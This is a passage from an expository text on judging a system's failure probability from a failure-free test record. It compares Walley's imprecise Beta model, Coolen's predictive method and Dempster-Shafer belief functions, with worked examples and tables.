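The upper probability of a failure equals 1 minus the lower probability of a pass. Coolen therefore suggests reading the lower probability as the evidence for an event, and 1 minus the upper probability as the evidence against it.

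A set of priors can distinguish evidence that a probability is one half from a lack of evidence. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that the usual symmetric priors give a pass a probability of one half both before any trials and after 100 passes and 100 failures. With one of Walley's sets of priors, the interval is 0 to 1 before the trials and 0.495 to 0.505 after them.

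### Why the set of all priors is useless

An assessor with no information might want to include every possible prior. The chance of failure on the next trial then lies anywhere from 0 to 1, and no clean record can narrow that interval. One of the included priors puts all its probability on p = 0.9, and a clean record cannot change that, just as it could not change Anna's certainty. The same is true of the priors that put all their probability on any other value below 1.

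Statisticians call an interval vacuous when it is as wide as possible. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) cites Walley's general result that vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs, whatever the data and however much there is.

Walley still had a reason to want the interval to be vacuous before the first trial. He thought ignorance should satisfy two principles. Under the symmetry principle, an ignorant person has no reason to favour one outcome over another. Under the embedding principle, the probability of an event shouldn't depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. He proved that only the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies both.

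The uniform prior violates the embedding principle, so listing ten kinds of failure instead of one raised its estimate tenfold. Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* gives the standard illustration, a bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows in advance.

He needed a set of priors whose probabilities of failure on the next trial range from 0 to 1, but which leaves out enough extreme priors that the assessor can learn from the test results. He called this state of belief near-ignorance.

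### The imprecise Beta model

Any beta prior can be written as Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t is its mean and s is its strength. The imprecise Beta model is the set of these priors with s fixed and t taking every value strictly between 0 and 1. Before testing, the probability of failure on the next trial is t under each prior, so the interval across the set is 0 to 1.

After n passes, each prior becomes Beta(st, s(1 − t) + n), and the chance of failure on the next trial is

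st/(n + s).

As t goes from 0 to 1, this goes from 0 to s/(n + s).

| | s = 1 | s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure before testing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Chance of failure after one pass | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Chance of failure after 3,000 passes | 0 to 0.00033 | 0 to 0.00067 |
| Highest 95% bound on p after 3,000 passes | 0.00100 | 0.00158 |
| Lowest chance that the next 3,000 trials all pass | 50% | 25% |

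The most pessimistic priors in the set have t close to 1 and put nearly all their weight on values of p near 1. A system with such a high p would almost certainly fail its first trial, so a single pass discredits those values. With s = 1, the highest 95% bound on p across the set equals the classical bound.

The upper limit is the failure rate the assessor would get by adding s imaginary failed trials to the record. The imprecise Dirichlet model, Walley's general version for several kinds of outcome, has the same limit, however many kinds of failure the assessor lists.

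The choice of s matters about as much as the choice of a did with a single beta prior, since doubling s almost doubles the upper limit when tests show no failures. As s approaches 0, the model approaches Haldane's prior and the upper limit falls to zero. If s has no upper bound, the model includes mixtures that approximate every prior, and Bernard notes that you then never learn anything.

For two outcomes, Jeffreys's prior has s = 1 and the uniform prior has s = 2, both with t = 1/2. Each prior therefore gives an estimate equal to half the upper limit in its column of the table. The usual choice is s = 2. Assessors can also choose s by asking how many passes in a row would make them halve their upper probability of failure, because s passes reduce it from 1 to 1/2.

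### Coolen's method without a prior

Frank Coolen's nonparametric predictive inference reaches a similar interval without a prior. It uses the statistician Bruce Hill's assumption that, once you have seen n numbers from some source, the next one is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps they create, including the spaces below the lowest and above the highest.

This applies to passes and failures if each trial has a severity and the system fails whenever the severity exceeds some unknown threshold. After 3,000 passes, the threshold must be above the most severe trial so far. The next trial has a probability of 3,000/3,001 of being less severe than that one, in which case the system passes. With probability 1/3,001 it is the most severe trial yet, and we don't know whether it exceeds the threshold. After n passes, the chance of failure on the next trial is therefore between 0 and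 1/(n + 1), the same as in the imprecise Beta model with s = 1.

The same reasoning gives an upper probability of m/(n + m) for at least one failure in the next m trials, because this is the chance that the most severe of all n + m trials is among those m. After 3,000 passes, the upper probability is 50% for the next 3,000 trials and 91% for the next 30,000. The 50% agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's 50:50 result.

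Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Bernoulli quantities*, use the method to plan tests for a system that needs eight working components. If the system has exactly eight, 792 components must be tested without a failure for the lower probability that the system works to reach 99%. One spare component reduces the number of tests to 77, and two spares reduce it to 33. The components in the system must be interchangeable with those tested.

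*On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures* (Coolen, 2006) applies the approach to failure rates over time. With no failures, the lower estimate of the rate is zero, so the upper estimate is mostly the one of interest. Coolen found that the upper estimate depends on the lengths of both the failure-free period and the future period being assessed, in a way that people may find surprising.

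For example, suppose an assessor converts m/(n + m) into the constant failure probability per trial that would produce it. After 3,000 passes, the result is 0.00033 for the next trial, 0.00023 for the next 3,000 and 0.00008 for the next 30,000. The result falls even though the system hasn't improved, because the assessor is uncertain about p and no single value of p can reproduce that uncertainty over every length of run. Coolen suggests predicting failures in the future period directly instead of first estimating a rate.

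### An application to common-cause failures

Redundant components sometimes fail together for a shared reason, but so rarely that the data often contain none of the worst cases. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) works through an example with four redundant components. Of the 36 failure events, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Before seeing the data, the analyst expected all four to fail in 0.5% of events.

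| Prior | Estimated share of events in which all four fail |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform | 2.5% |
| Jeffreys | 1.3% |
| Mean of 0.5%, s = 10 | 0.11% |
| Mean of 0.5%, s = 2 | 0.03% |
| Mean from 0 to 0.5%, s from 1 to 10 | 0 to 0.11% |

Troffaes and his co-authors found the spread between the standard priors "somewhat alarming", but they also rejected the usual s = 2. With that choice, seeing no events of a given type among 36 reduces the estimate of that type's share from 0.5% to one nineteenth of that. This is far too much, because there would be an 83% chance of seeing none even if the true share were 0.5%. In an earlier poster, *Modelling Common-Cause Failures Under Severe Prior Uncertainty*, Troffaes and Kelly (2011) called s = 2 "usually a horrible choice" because it gives zero counts too much influence.

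They address this by letting s vary as well as t. The upper value of s is the number of single-component failures the analyst would need to see before halving the upper probability of several components failing together. The lower value is the number of multiple failures the analyst would need to see before halving the lower probability of a single one. They chose 10 for the upper value and 1 for the lower. The low value matters if multiple failures appear, because the analyst will then want to abandon the prior quickly. The interval also widens when the data contradict the prior.

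Even with s = 10, the upper limit of 0.11% is less than a twentieth of the uniform prior's estimate. This limit depends heavily on the analyst's 0.5%.

The problem is worse in the running example. Suppose an expert says the chance of failure on the first trial is at most 0.001. With s = 2, two passes halve that figure, and 3,000 passes reduce the upper limit to 6.7 × 10^-7, even though a system with p = 0.001 would pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. With s = 1,000, halving the figure takes 1,000 passes, and the upper limit after 3,000 is a more believable 0.00025. A value of s that suits an assessor with no opinion can be much too small for one who expects failures to be rare.

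The upper limit on a whole system's failure probability also depends on whether the assessor assumes that its parts fail independently. Troffaes and Coolen, in *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, consider a system that fails only if components A and B both fail. Suppose each has passed 3,000 separate trials and s = 1. If A and B are assumed independent, the upper probability of system failure is 1.1 × 10^-7. Without that assumption, their formula gives 1.7 × 10^-4, about 1,500 times as much.

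The same formulas apply when results are lost. If 30 of the 3,000 results are missing and nobody knows why, the assessor must allow for all 30 having been failures. With s = 1, the upper limit then rises from 0.00033 to 0.0103.

### A detector that sometimes misses failures

The intervals so far assume that the detector catches every failure. If it can miss one, however rarely, a clean record doesn't narrow the imprecise Beta model's interval at all.

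Suppose the detector misses each failure with a small probability e. A trial then looks like a pass with probability

1 − p + ep,

and n trials all look like passes with that probability raised to the power n. For a system that always fails, this is e^n, which is tiny but greater than zero.

With a perfect detector, a system that always fails can't produce a clean record, so the first pass shifts the weight elsewhere even for priors that put nearly all of it near p = 1. An imperfect detector can miss failures, so a clean record is possible even at p = 1. However long that record is, the set includes priors with t so close to 1 that the posterior stays near p = 1, because an assessor with such a prior would treat every apparent pass as a missed failure. The upper limit is therefore 1 again, and the interval is 0 to 1, as it was before testing.

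If the data have a positive probability under every possible value of the unknown rates, any quantity whose interval was vacuous before the data still has a vacuous interval afterwards. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani proved this for the imprecise Dirichlet model in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (2005), and Piatti and colleagues extended it to all near-ignorant sets of priors in 2009. One of their examples is a medical test used to estimate how common a disease is. However accurate the test, no number of results narrows that interval unless at least one kind of error is impossible. If a check for failures can raise false alarms but never misses a failure, the false alarms don't weaken the evidence from a clean record, because a system that always fails still couldn't produce one.

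The priors responsible are very extreme. If the detector misses 1% of failures, a prior in the set with s = 1 stays near p = 1 after 3,000 apparent passes only if it initially assigned the first trial a probability of passing of about 3 × 10^-5,997 or less. In an example by Piatti and colleagues with a 20% error rate, the upper probability appears to be 0.34 on a graph covering all values of t, and its rise to 1 is visible only in a close-up of t above 0.99999.

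An assessor can exclude these priors. If t is at most 0.999 in the running example, the upper limit with the 1% detector is about 0.00034, almost the same as with a perfect one. But the assessor is then claiming that the system has at least a one in a thousand chance of passing its first trial, which is a belief about the system, though a very weak one. Piatti and his co-authors accept this, and suggest that researchers look for states of belief that are very weak but stronger than near-ignorance. In engineering this claim is easy to justify, because anybody who has built a system has grounds for thinking that it sometimes works.

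### Evidence with a lower probability of zero

In the calculations above, the assessor updated every prior separately and reported the range of the results. Another updating rule gives different results when the evidence has a lower probability of zero. *An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models*, a 2012 paper, defines both rules.

Under natural extension, the answer is vacuous whenever the lower probability of the evidence is zero. Under regular extension, the assessor discards any prior that gave the evidence zero probability and updates the rest. The answer is then vacuous only if the upper probability of the evidence is also zero.

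Suppose an assessor's set contains one prior that assigns probability 1 to p = 0 and another that assigns equal probability to p = 0.0001 and p = 0.001. Then the system fails. The first prior assigned zero probability to a failure, so under natural extension the probability that the next trial fails is anywhere from 0 to 1. Under regular extension, the assessor drops the first prior and uses the second, which puts that probability at 0.00092.

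The choice of extension also affects records with no failures. In the imprecise Beta model, the chance of passing the first trial is 1 − t, which can be as close to 0 as you like, so the lower probability of even a single pass is 0. Under natural extension, the interval therefore stays at 0 to 1 however many passes follow. The useful interval from 0 to s/(n + s) requires regular extension.

Natural extension is the more cautious rule, because it adds nothing to the bets the assessor has already accepted. But it can misrepresent what people believe. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two quantities that together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Any exact value of the first has probability zero, yet someone who learns that value still has an ordinary bell curve for the second. The paper instead starts from the set of bets a person would accept,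 which can include bets they would accept after an event of probability zero. This resembles Popper's approach.

Regular extension removes only priors that gave the evidence a probability of exactly zero. Anna's prior put all its probability on p = 10^-9. If the set contained her prior and Ben's, the interval after 3,000 passes and then two failures would run from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Her prior gave those failures a tiny positive probability, so it would stay in the set and keep the lower limit at one in a billion.

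### The lower limit stays at zero

Under the imprecise Beta model and Coolen's method, the lower probability of failure stays at zero if every test passes, no matter how many tests are run. A critic can object that this lower bound is useless, since no engineer thinks a complicated program has no chance of failing.

A lower limit of zero can be defended using Coolen's reading of lower probability, in which the limit measures the evidence that the system can fail. A record without failures contains no such evidence. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner interpret a limit of zero as an absence of strong evidence that failure is possible. Unlike a prior of zero, the limit can rise with new evidence. If trial 3,001 fails, the interval with s = 1 moves from [0, 0.00033] to [0.00033, 0.00067], whereas Anna's zero prior for p = 0.001 would have stayed at zero.

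This is a good defence of the zero as a summary of the tests. The zero also doesn't affect decisions that depend only on the upper limit, as they usually do when a regulator checks a system against a maximum failure probability.

The objection is much stronger when a low estimate is the dangerous one. After 13,000 correct negatives in the newborn screening programme, the imprecise Beta model with s = 1 puts the false-positive rate between 0 and 1 in 13,001. The probability that Casey had the disorder is then between 4.9% and 100%. The prior based on expert judgement gave 5.3%, which her parents could have used. They would have learned very little from the interval, even though the experts had good reason to think that false positives occur.

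More passes can't raise the lower limit, so an assessor who needs a higher one has to find other evidence, such as faults in a related product. Suppose this evidence justifies a prior chance of failure of at least 0.0001, while the expert's maximum is still 0.001 and s is 1,000. After 3,000 passes, the interval is 0.000025 to 0.00025.

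## Represent ignorance with a belief function

Walley expressed ignorance as a large set of priors, but each prior in the set still divides all of its probability among the possible answers. With a belief function, an assessor can leave part of the probability uncommitted. Arthur Dempster developed the method in the 1960s for problems such as trials that pass or fail, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. For 3,000 trials without a failure, Dempster's method gives the same 95% bound as the rule of three. It requires an assumption about hidden random numbers instead of a prior.

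### Mass, belief and plausibility

*Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) introduces the theory with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports that the murderer was a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time, in which case his report means nothing. The evidence therefore has an 80% chance of meaning "Peter or John" and a 20% chance of meaning only "one of the three".

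These two numbers are masses. A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of possible answers. The mass on a set is the support for the answer being in that set, and for nothing more specific, so nobody has to divide the 80% between Peter and John.

The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that don't contradict it. In symbols, with m for mass,

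Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B inside A,

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A.

It follows that Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). The belief that Peter is guilty is 0, because no mass is assigned to him alone, but the plausibility is 1. For Mary, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.2.

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the next trial of a system will fail. The assessor can assign mass to "fails", to "does not fail", or to the set containing both. Mass on the set containing both does not commit the assessor to either answer.

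| Evidence | Mass on "fails" | Mass on "does not fail" | Mass on both together | Belief in failure | Plausibility of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An all-clear from a tool that works 90% of the time | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mixed evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| An all-clear from a tool that is never wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the vacuous belief function, which represents complete ignorance by putting all the mass on the whole set of answers. If the assessor leaves no mass uncommitted, as in the bottom row, belief and plausibility are equal and the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution.

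Dempster later suggested describing any claim with three numbers, which Zhang and Liu call the probability for it, the probability against it and the probability of "don't know". In the row of mixed evidence, the three numbers for failure are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

### Belief of zero and plausibility of zero

Three of the four rows give failure a belief of 0, although they describe very different situations. A belief of 0 means only that no evidence supports the claim, and later evidence can raise it, whereas a plausibility of 0 means the evidence has ruled the claim out.

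A plausibility of 0 is as permanent as a prior of 0. When assessors combine two pieces of evidence with Dempster's rule, they keep only the possibilities that both pieces allow. If the infallible all-clear has excluded failure, no later evidence can make failure plausible again. If the later evidence also excludes a pass, no possibility remains and the rule gives no answer, just as Bayes' theorem gives 0/0 when something happens that the assessor had considered impossible.

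The maker of the Therac-25 confused a belief of 0 with a plausibility of 0 in its reply to the hospital in Yakima. The lack of known cases could justify a belief of 0 in a malfunction, but the company ruled one out, which amounts to a plausibility of 0 and needs much stronger evidence.

Leaving a possibility off the list of answers has the same effect, and Denœux points out that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw a particular scenario.

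### Dempster's argument for a clean record

*New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data* (Dempster, 1966) derives upper and lower probabilities for trials with two outcomes. Dempster starts from how a programmer would simulate a system with failure probability p, drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each trial and recording a failure if the number is at most p. He then treats each real trial as if it had a hidden number of this kind. *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* (Martin, Zhang and Liu, 2010) sets out the general argument, which runs as follows for a record with no failures.

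1. Each of the n trials has a hidden number, and the trial fails if that number is at most p.
2. Every trial passed, so every hidden number is greater than p. Therefore p is below the smallest of them, V.
3. Nobody has seen V. Before the tests, each hidden number was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and Dempster "continues to believe" this after seeing the results. V is greater than a given value t only if all n numbers are, which has probability (1 − t)^n.
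4. If V is at most t, the record implies that p is below t. The belief that p is at most t is therefore 1 − (1 − t)^n.
5. Whatever V is, values of p close to 0 remain possible. The record never contradicts the claim that p is at most t, so the plausibility of that claim is 1.

The belief that p exceeds t is therefore 0, and its plausibility is (1 − t)^n. With 3,000 trials, the belief that p is at most 0.001 is 1 − 0.0497, or 95%. This matches the rule of three exactly, because the rule's bound comes from setting the same expression, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. The belief that p is at most 0.0001 is only 26%.

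The claim that the system is perfect has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, however many trials it passes. Unlike a beta prior, Dempster's method does not rule out perfection, but it gives it no support. This agrees with the worst-case result in conservative Bayesian inference, where passing tests did not raise the probability of perfection.

Records that contain failures need one more step, because some combinations of hidden numbers are then impossible. Suppose one trial fails and another passes. The first hidden number must be at most p and the second must be greater than p, so the first must be smaller than the second. Half of all pairs break this condition. Dempster discards them and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1.

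If trial 3,001 fails, p must lie between the smallest and the second-smallest hidden number. The belief that p is at most 0.001 then drops from 95% to 80%. The belief that p exceeds 0.001 rises from 0 to 5%, and the plausibility that p is 0 falls permanently to 0.

### The hidden numbers after the tests

The statistician R. A. Fisher used the same step in the 1930s in his fiducial argument, which was meant to give probabilities for an unknown quantity without a prior. His argument works best when the data and the hidden number together determine a single value of that quantity. In pass-or-fail trials they determine only a range of values, so Dempster's answer is an interval.

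The step is harder to accept when the assessor knows something about the system. An earlier example had 999,000 systems with p = 0.002 and 1,000 with p = 0.0001. Only 23% of the systems that passed 3,000 trials had a p below 0.001, but Dempster's belief that p is below 0.001 is 95% for each of them. Most of the systems that passed had p = 0.002 and passed because their hidden numbers all happened to be above 0.002. The hidden numbers of systems that passed are so often larger than usual that an assessor who knows the population can't keep treating them as uniform.

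In *Statistical inference with belief functions*, Cuzzolin (2026) objects that nobody can observe the hidden variables and that the same statistical model allows more than one choice of them. The choice matters when trials have more than two outcomes. According to *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024), Dempster proposed a symmetrical version in 1966 because the simplest one treats the outcomes unequally.

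When tests show no failures, at least one other natural choice gives the same answer. Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, uses a single hidden number for the total count of failures. No failures occur if that number is below (1 − p)^n, so we can again derive a belief of 1 − (1 − t)^n that p is at most t.

Martin and colleagues also object that Dempster's theory does not guarantee how often its beliefs will be misleading. In the running example, the 95% belief has the same guarantee as the classical 95% bound, because the two correspond. The theory provides no such guarantee for other claims and other kinds of data.

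Liu therefore changes the step in which Dempster continues to believe that the hidden number is uniform. Liu predicts the hidden number with a random set large enough that it rarely misses. If the set is an interval centred on one half, the belief that p is at most 0.001 after 3,000 passes is 1 − 2 × 0.0497, or 90%. A one-sided interval that always extends up to 1 gives 95% again. The centred interval gives a lower figure because it also guards against errors in the other direction. Cuzzolin regards such random sets as an extra layer of construction with no link to anything observable.

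### The next trial

The next trial also has a hidden number, and the trial fails if that number is at most p. The assessor knows only that p is below V, so the trial must pass if its number is at least V and could pass or fail if its number is smaller.

The new number is smaller than V only if it is the smallest of all n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The mass on "does not fail" is therefore n/(n + 1), the mass on "fails" is 0, and the remaining 1/(n + 1) is assigned to the two answers together, without being divided between them. Failure has belief 0 and plausibility 1/(n + 1), which is 0.00033 after 3,000 passes.

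Coolen's method and the imprecise Beta model with s = 1 gave the same interval. Coolen's argument is almost the same as Dempster's, with the severity of a trial in place of the hidden number. The methods also give the same results for longer runs, and the plausibility of at least one failure in the next 3,000 trials is again 50%.

The imprecise Beta model and Dempster's method give different results if the detector can miss failures. In the imprecise Beta model, missing even a tiny fraction of failures returns the upper limit to 1. In Dempster's method, if the detector misses 1% of failures, a trial shows up as a failure only if its hidden number is at most 0.99p. A record with no detected failures then implies that 0.99p is below V, and the belief that p is at most 0.001 falls only from 95.0% to 94.9%. The plausibility that the next trial fails is 0.00034.

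Most engineers would expect this answer. It comes from assuming that the hidden numbers stay uniform, which excludes the extreme priors that made the other interval useless.

### A belief function from the likelihood alone

In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed a way to construct a belief function without hidden numbers. The plausibility of each value of p is the likelihood of the record at that value divided by the largest likelihood at any value. The plausibility of a range is the highest plausibility of any value in it.

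Denœux derives this rule from three requirements:

- The belief function should depend only on the likelihood.
- Combining it with a prior distribution should give the Bayesian posterior.
- It should commit the assessor to as little as the other two requirements allow.

For a clean record, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n, which has a maximum of 1 at p = 0. The plausibility that p exceeds t is therefore (1 − t)^n, and the belief that p is at most t is 1 − (1 − t)^n. Dempster's method gives the same formulas, so an assessor with a clean record doesn't have to choose between the two methods, which differ only once a failure occurs.

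| After 3,001 trials with one failure | Dempster's method | Likelihood-based method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that p is at most 0.001 | 80% | 59% |
| Plausibility that p is at most 0.001 | 95% | 100% |
| Chance that the next trial fails, from belief to plausibility | 0.00033 to 0.00067 | 0.00009 to 0.00100 |

A flaw in the likelihood-based method is that its answer can depend on how the trials are grouped. If the assessor turns the 3,000 passes into one belief function and the single failure into another, then combines them with Dempster's rule, the belief that p is at most 0.001 is 80%. Treating all 3,001 trials as one record gives 59%. Denœux concedes that this looks like a weak point, but adds that the fault may lie in Dempster's rule, which others have questioned as a way of combining statistical evidence. Multiplying the plausibilities of each value of p and rescaling them, instead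 of using Dempster's rule, gives 59% both ways.

Dempster's method can give an exact value a very low plausibility even when that value fits the data best. If 100 of 10,000 trials fail, the best-fitting value is p = 0.01, but Dempster's method gives it a plausibility of only about 4%, while the likelihood-based method gives it 100%. Martin and colleagues warn that for exact claims, especially in problems with many unknowns, Dempster's plausibilities can be so close to 0 that they are useless.

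Cuzzolin objects that the likelihood-based method always produces nested sets, so it uses only a small part of what belief functions can express. This is not a drawback when tests show no failures, because Dempster's sets are then all ranges that start at 0, so they are nested too.

### Adding what is known beforehand

An assessor who has prior information can express it as another belief function and combine it with the test record. If the prior is a full probability distribution, the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. A value of p is compatible with the record only if it lies below V, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Dempster's rule therefore multiplies the prior probability of each value by its likelihood and rescales, as Bayes' theorem does. For the population of a million systems, the belief that p is at most 0.001 drops from 95% to the correct 23%.

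A vacuous prior adds nothing, and the belief stays at 95%. A partial prior commits some of the mass and leaves the rest free. The assessor who was 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 can put a mass of 0.8 on the range from 0 to 0.0001 and 0.2 on the whole range from 0 to 1. The 0.8 already implies that p is at most 0.001, and the other 0.2 relies on the tests, so the belief is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99.

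Cuzzolin describes Larry Wasserman's proposal for using the same partial prior differently. Wasserman treats it as a set of ordinary priors, updates each one by Bayes' theorem and reports the range of results. The lowest probability that p is at most 0.001 is a/(a + b). The value of a is the sum of each mass times the smallest likelihood on its range, using 0 if the range includes values above 0.001. The value of b is the sum of each mass times the largest likelihood among the values above 0.001 in its range. This gives a = 0.8 × 0.741 = 0.593 and b = 0.2 × 0.0497 = 0.0099, so the lowest probability is 98.4%. Conservative Bayesian inference gave the same figure from the same belief.

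| Prior information | Belief to plausibility that p is at most 0.001, by Dempster's rule | Range over all compatible priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 | 99.0% to 100% | 98.4% to 100% |
| 99.9% on p = 0.002 and 0.1% on p = 0.0001 | 23% | 23% |

The two approaches agree with a full prior and nearly agree with this partial prior. With no prior information they differ as much as possible, because a record with no failures can't narrow the range over all priors. A belief of 95% is therefore not a minimum that every Bayesian would accept, so it is a mistake to report it as a worst case.

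### The dispute over meaning

Shafer interpreted a belief function as a description of evidence. In his standard example, someone sends a true statement in a code chosen at random from a known list. The receiver knows the chance of each code but not which one the sender used, so he decodes the message with every code. The mass on a set is the chance that the message meant "the answer is in this set". Denœux explains that a Bayesian compares the situation to one where chance determines the truth, while a user of belief functions compares it to one where chance determines what the evidence means.

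This reading fits Dempster's argument well. The hidden numbers correspond to the code, and each possible set of them turns "3,000 passes" into a different statement about p. For 95% of these sets, the statement is that p is below a bound of 0.001 or less.

Philippe Smets dropped the random code. In his transferable belief model, a belief function represents what a person believes and needs no underlying probability distribution. Dempster (2007) describes the model as aimed at difficult decisions under uncertainty. Smets applied it to repeated trials in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), starting from requirements on how beliefs should change after a success.

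His treatment also covers trials with missing outcomes, which contribute nothing to the result. If 30 of the 3,000 results were lost and the rest were passes, Dempster's formula would raise the plausibility of a failure on the next trial only from 1/3,001 to 1/2,971. The upper limit under the imprecise Beta model rose to 0.0103, because all 30 might have been failures. Ignoring the lost results is reasonable if they were lost for reasons unrelated to the outcome, but it would be badly wrong if the system's failures also crashed the logging software.

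Others treat a belief function as a special kind of set of probabilities, with belief as the lowest probability in the set and plausibility as the highest. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) takes this view and derives a new updating rule from it. This interpretation is mathematically valid for any single belief function, but Cuzzolin regards it as incompatible with Dempster's rule. For example, in the table's row with no prior information, updating every probability in the set gives 0% to 100%, while Dempster's rule gives 95% to 100%. Denœux accepts this incompatibility and denies that belief functions are a theory of imprecise probabilities.

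Walley objected that belief functions can't represent every reasonable set of probabilities. In an example of his that Denœux retells, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each toss has a probability of one half of landing heads. The chance of two heads may be as low as 0. The chance of at least one head may be as low as one half, which happens if the second toss always copies the first. But a belief function that assigns one half to heads on each toss and 0 to two heads must assign at least one head a belief of 1, so it can't describe the situation, although a set of probabilities can. An assessor would face the same difficulty if they knew how often each of two safety channels fails but not how their failures are related.

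A defender can reply that belief functions were never meant to describe every set of probabilities. This reply is valid under Shafer's interpretation, which starts from a piece of evidence with a known chance of meaning one thing or another. It doesn't help an assessor whose knowledge consists of limits on probabilities.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when people usually want the probability that the claim is true. Denœux also defines belief as the probability that the evidence implies the claim. The objection matters most to anyone who turns beliefs directly into bets. After 3,000 passes, the belief that the next trial will fail is 0 because the evidence doesn't prove that it will. An insurer who therefore covered failures for free would be wrong to assume there was no risk.

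Cuzzolin (2024) reports in *Reasoning with random sets* that Shafer and Jacques Dubucs have proposed a betting interpretation that avoids this. On the usual view, stating a probability means offering to bet at the corresponding odds. They suggest that it can instead mean judging that no strategy for betting at those odds will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Both views suit ordinary probabilities, but Shafer and Dubucs argue that only theirs suits belief functions and can justify Dempster's rule.

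No interpretation of belief functions is generally accepted. Dempster and Shafer themselves complained of continuing confusion about how to interpret the theory. They also said that it had not settled how to decide whether two bodies of evidence are independent, or what to do if they aren't. Test results within a failure-free record count as independent evidence because the trials are independent. But an assessor who wants to add a code review or a designer's safety argument has to decide whether it is independent of the test results.

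## Combine the test record with other evidence

Regulators rarely judge a critical system on its tests alone. In many industries they ask for a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe, based on test reports, design reviews, mathematical proofs, expert opinion and component failure data. Someone then has to decide how much confidence the combined evidence justifies. Dempster's rule can combine belief functions based on different pieces of evidence, but it requires the pieces to be independent and can give startling results when they conflict.

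### Dempster's rule step by step

Suppose an assessor calls a program acceptable if its p is at most 0.001. After 3,000 clean trials, Dempster's method assigns a mass of 0.95 to "acceptable" and leaves 0.05 uncommitted. An engineer then reviews the code and dislikes some of the error handling. She assigns 0.5 to "acceptable" and 0.3 to "unacceptable", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

The assessor multiplies each mass from the tests by each mass from the review and assigns each product to the set of answers consistent with both.

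| | Review: acceptable (0.5) | Review: unacceptable (0.3) | Review: uncommitted (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests: acceptable (0.95) | acceptable, 0.475 | conflict, 0.285 | acceptable, 0.190 |
| Tests: uncommitted (0.05) | acceptable, 0.025 | unacceptable, 0.015 | uncommitted, 0.010 |

No answer fits the cell marked "conflict", so the assessor drops its 0.285 and divides everything else by the remaining 0.715. This leaves 0.965 on "acceptable", 0.021 on "unacceptable" and 0.014 uncommitted. Aguirre, Sallak and Schön, in *Transferable Belief Model for incorporating failure dependencies in reliability analysis*, give the general formula:

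m(H) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs A, B whose overlap is H] / (1 − k),

where k is the total conflict. The belief that the program is acceptable has risen from 95% to 96.5% despite the engineer's complaints, because her review supports the program more than it counts against it. The plausibility has fallen from 100% to 97.9%.

Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever the order of combination, but it assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose two reviewers each put 0.9 on "acceptable" and leave 0.1 uncommitted. The rule gives a combined belief of 0.99. If one of them copied the other's report, the right figure is 0.9. If the assessor doesn't know how the reviews are related, the chance that both are worthless could be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the belief could be anything from 0.9 to 1. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises the rule from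 independent sources to dependent ones, with a different combination for each way the sources might be related.

### Zadeh's example

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with an example in which two doctors diagnose one patient. One doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other products, which total 0.9999, combine conflicting diagnoses, so the rule discards them and divides 0.0001 by the remaining 0.0001. This gives a belief of 1 in a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

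This happens because each doctor gave zero to the other's main diagnosis, which rules it out however strongly the other doctor believes it. Suppose instead that each doctor gives 0.98 to their own main diagnosis, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.01 to the other doctor's main diagnosis. Before rescaling, meningitis and concussion get 0.0098 each and a tumour gets 0.0001. After rescaling, the belief in a tumour is only 0.5%, and the other two have 49.7% each.

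As with priors, a positive belief can be too small to help. If each doctor had assigned a belief of one in a million to the remaining disease, the combined belief in a tumour would still be 98%.

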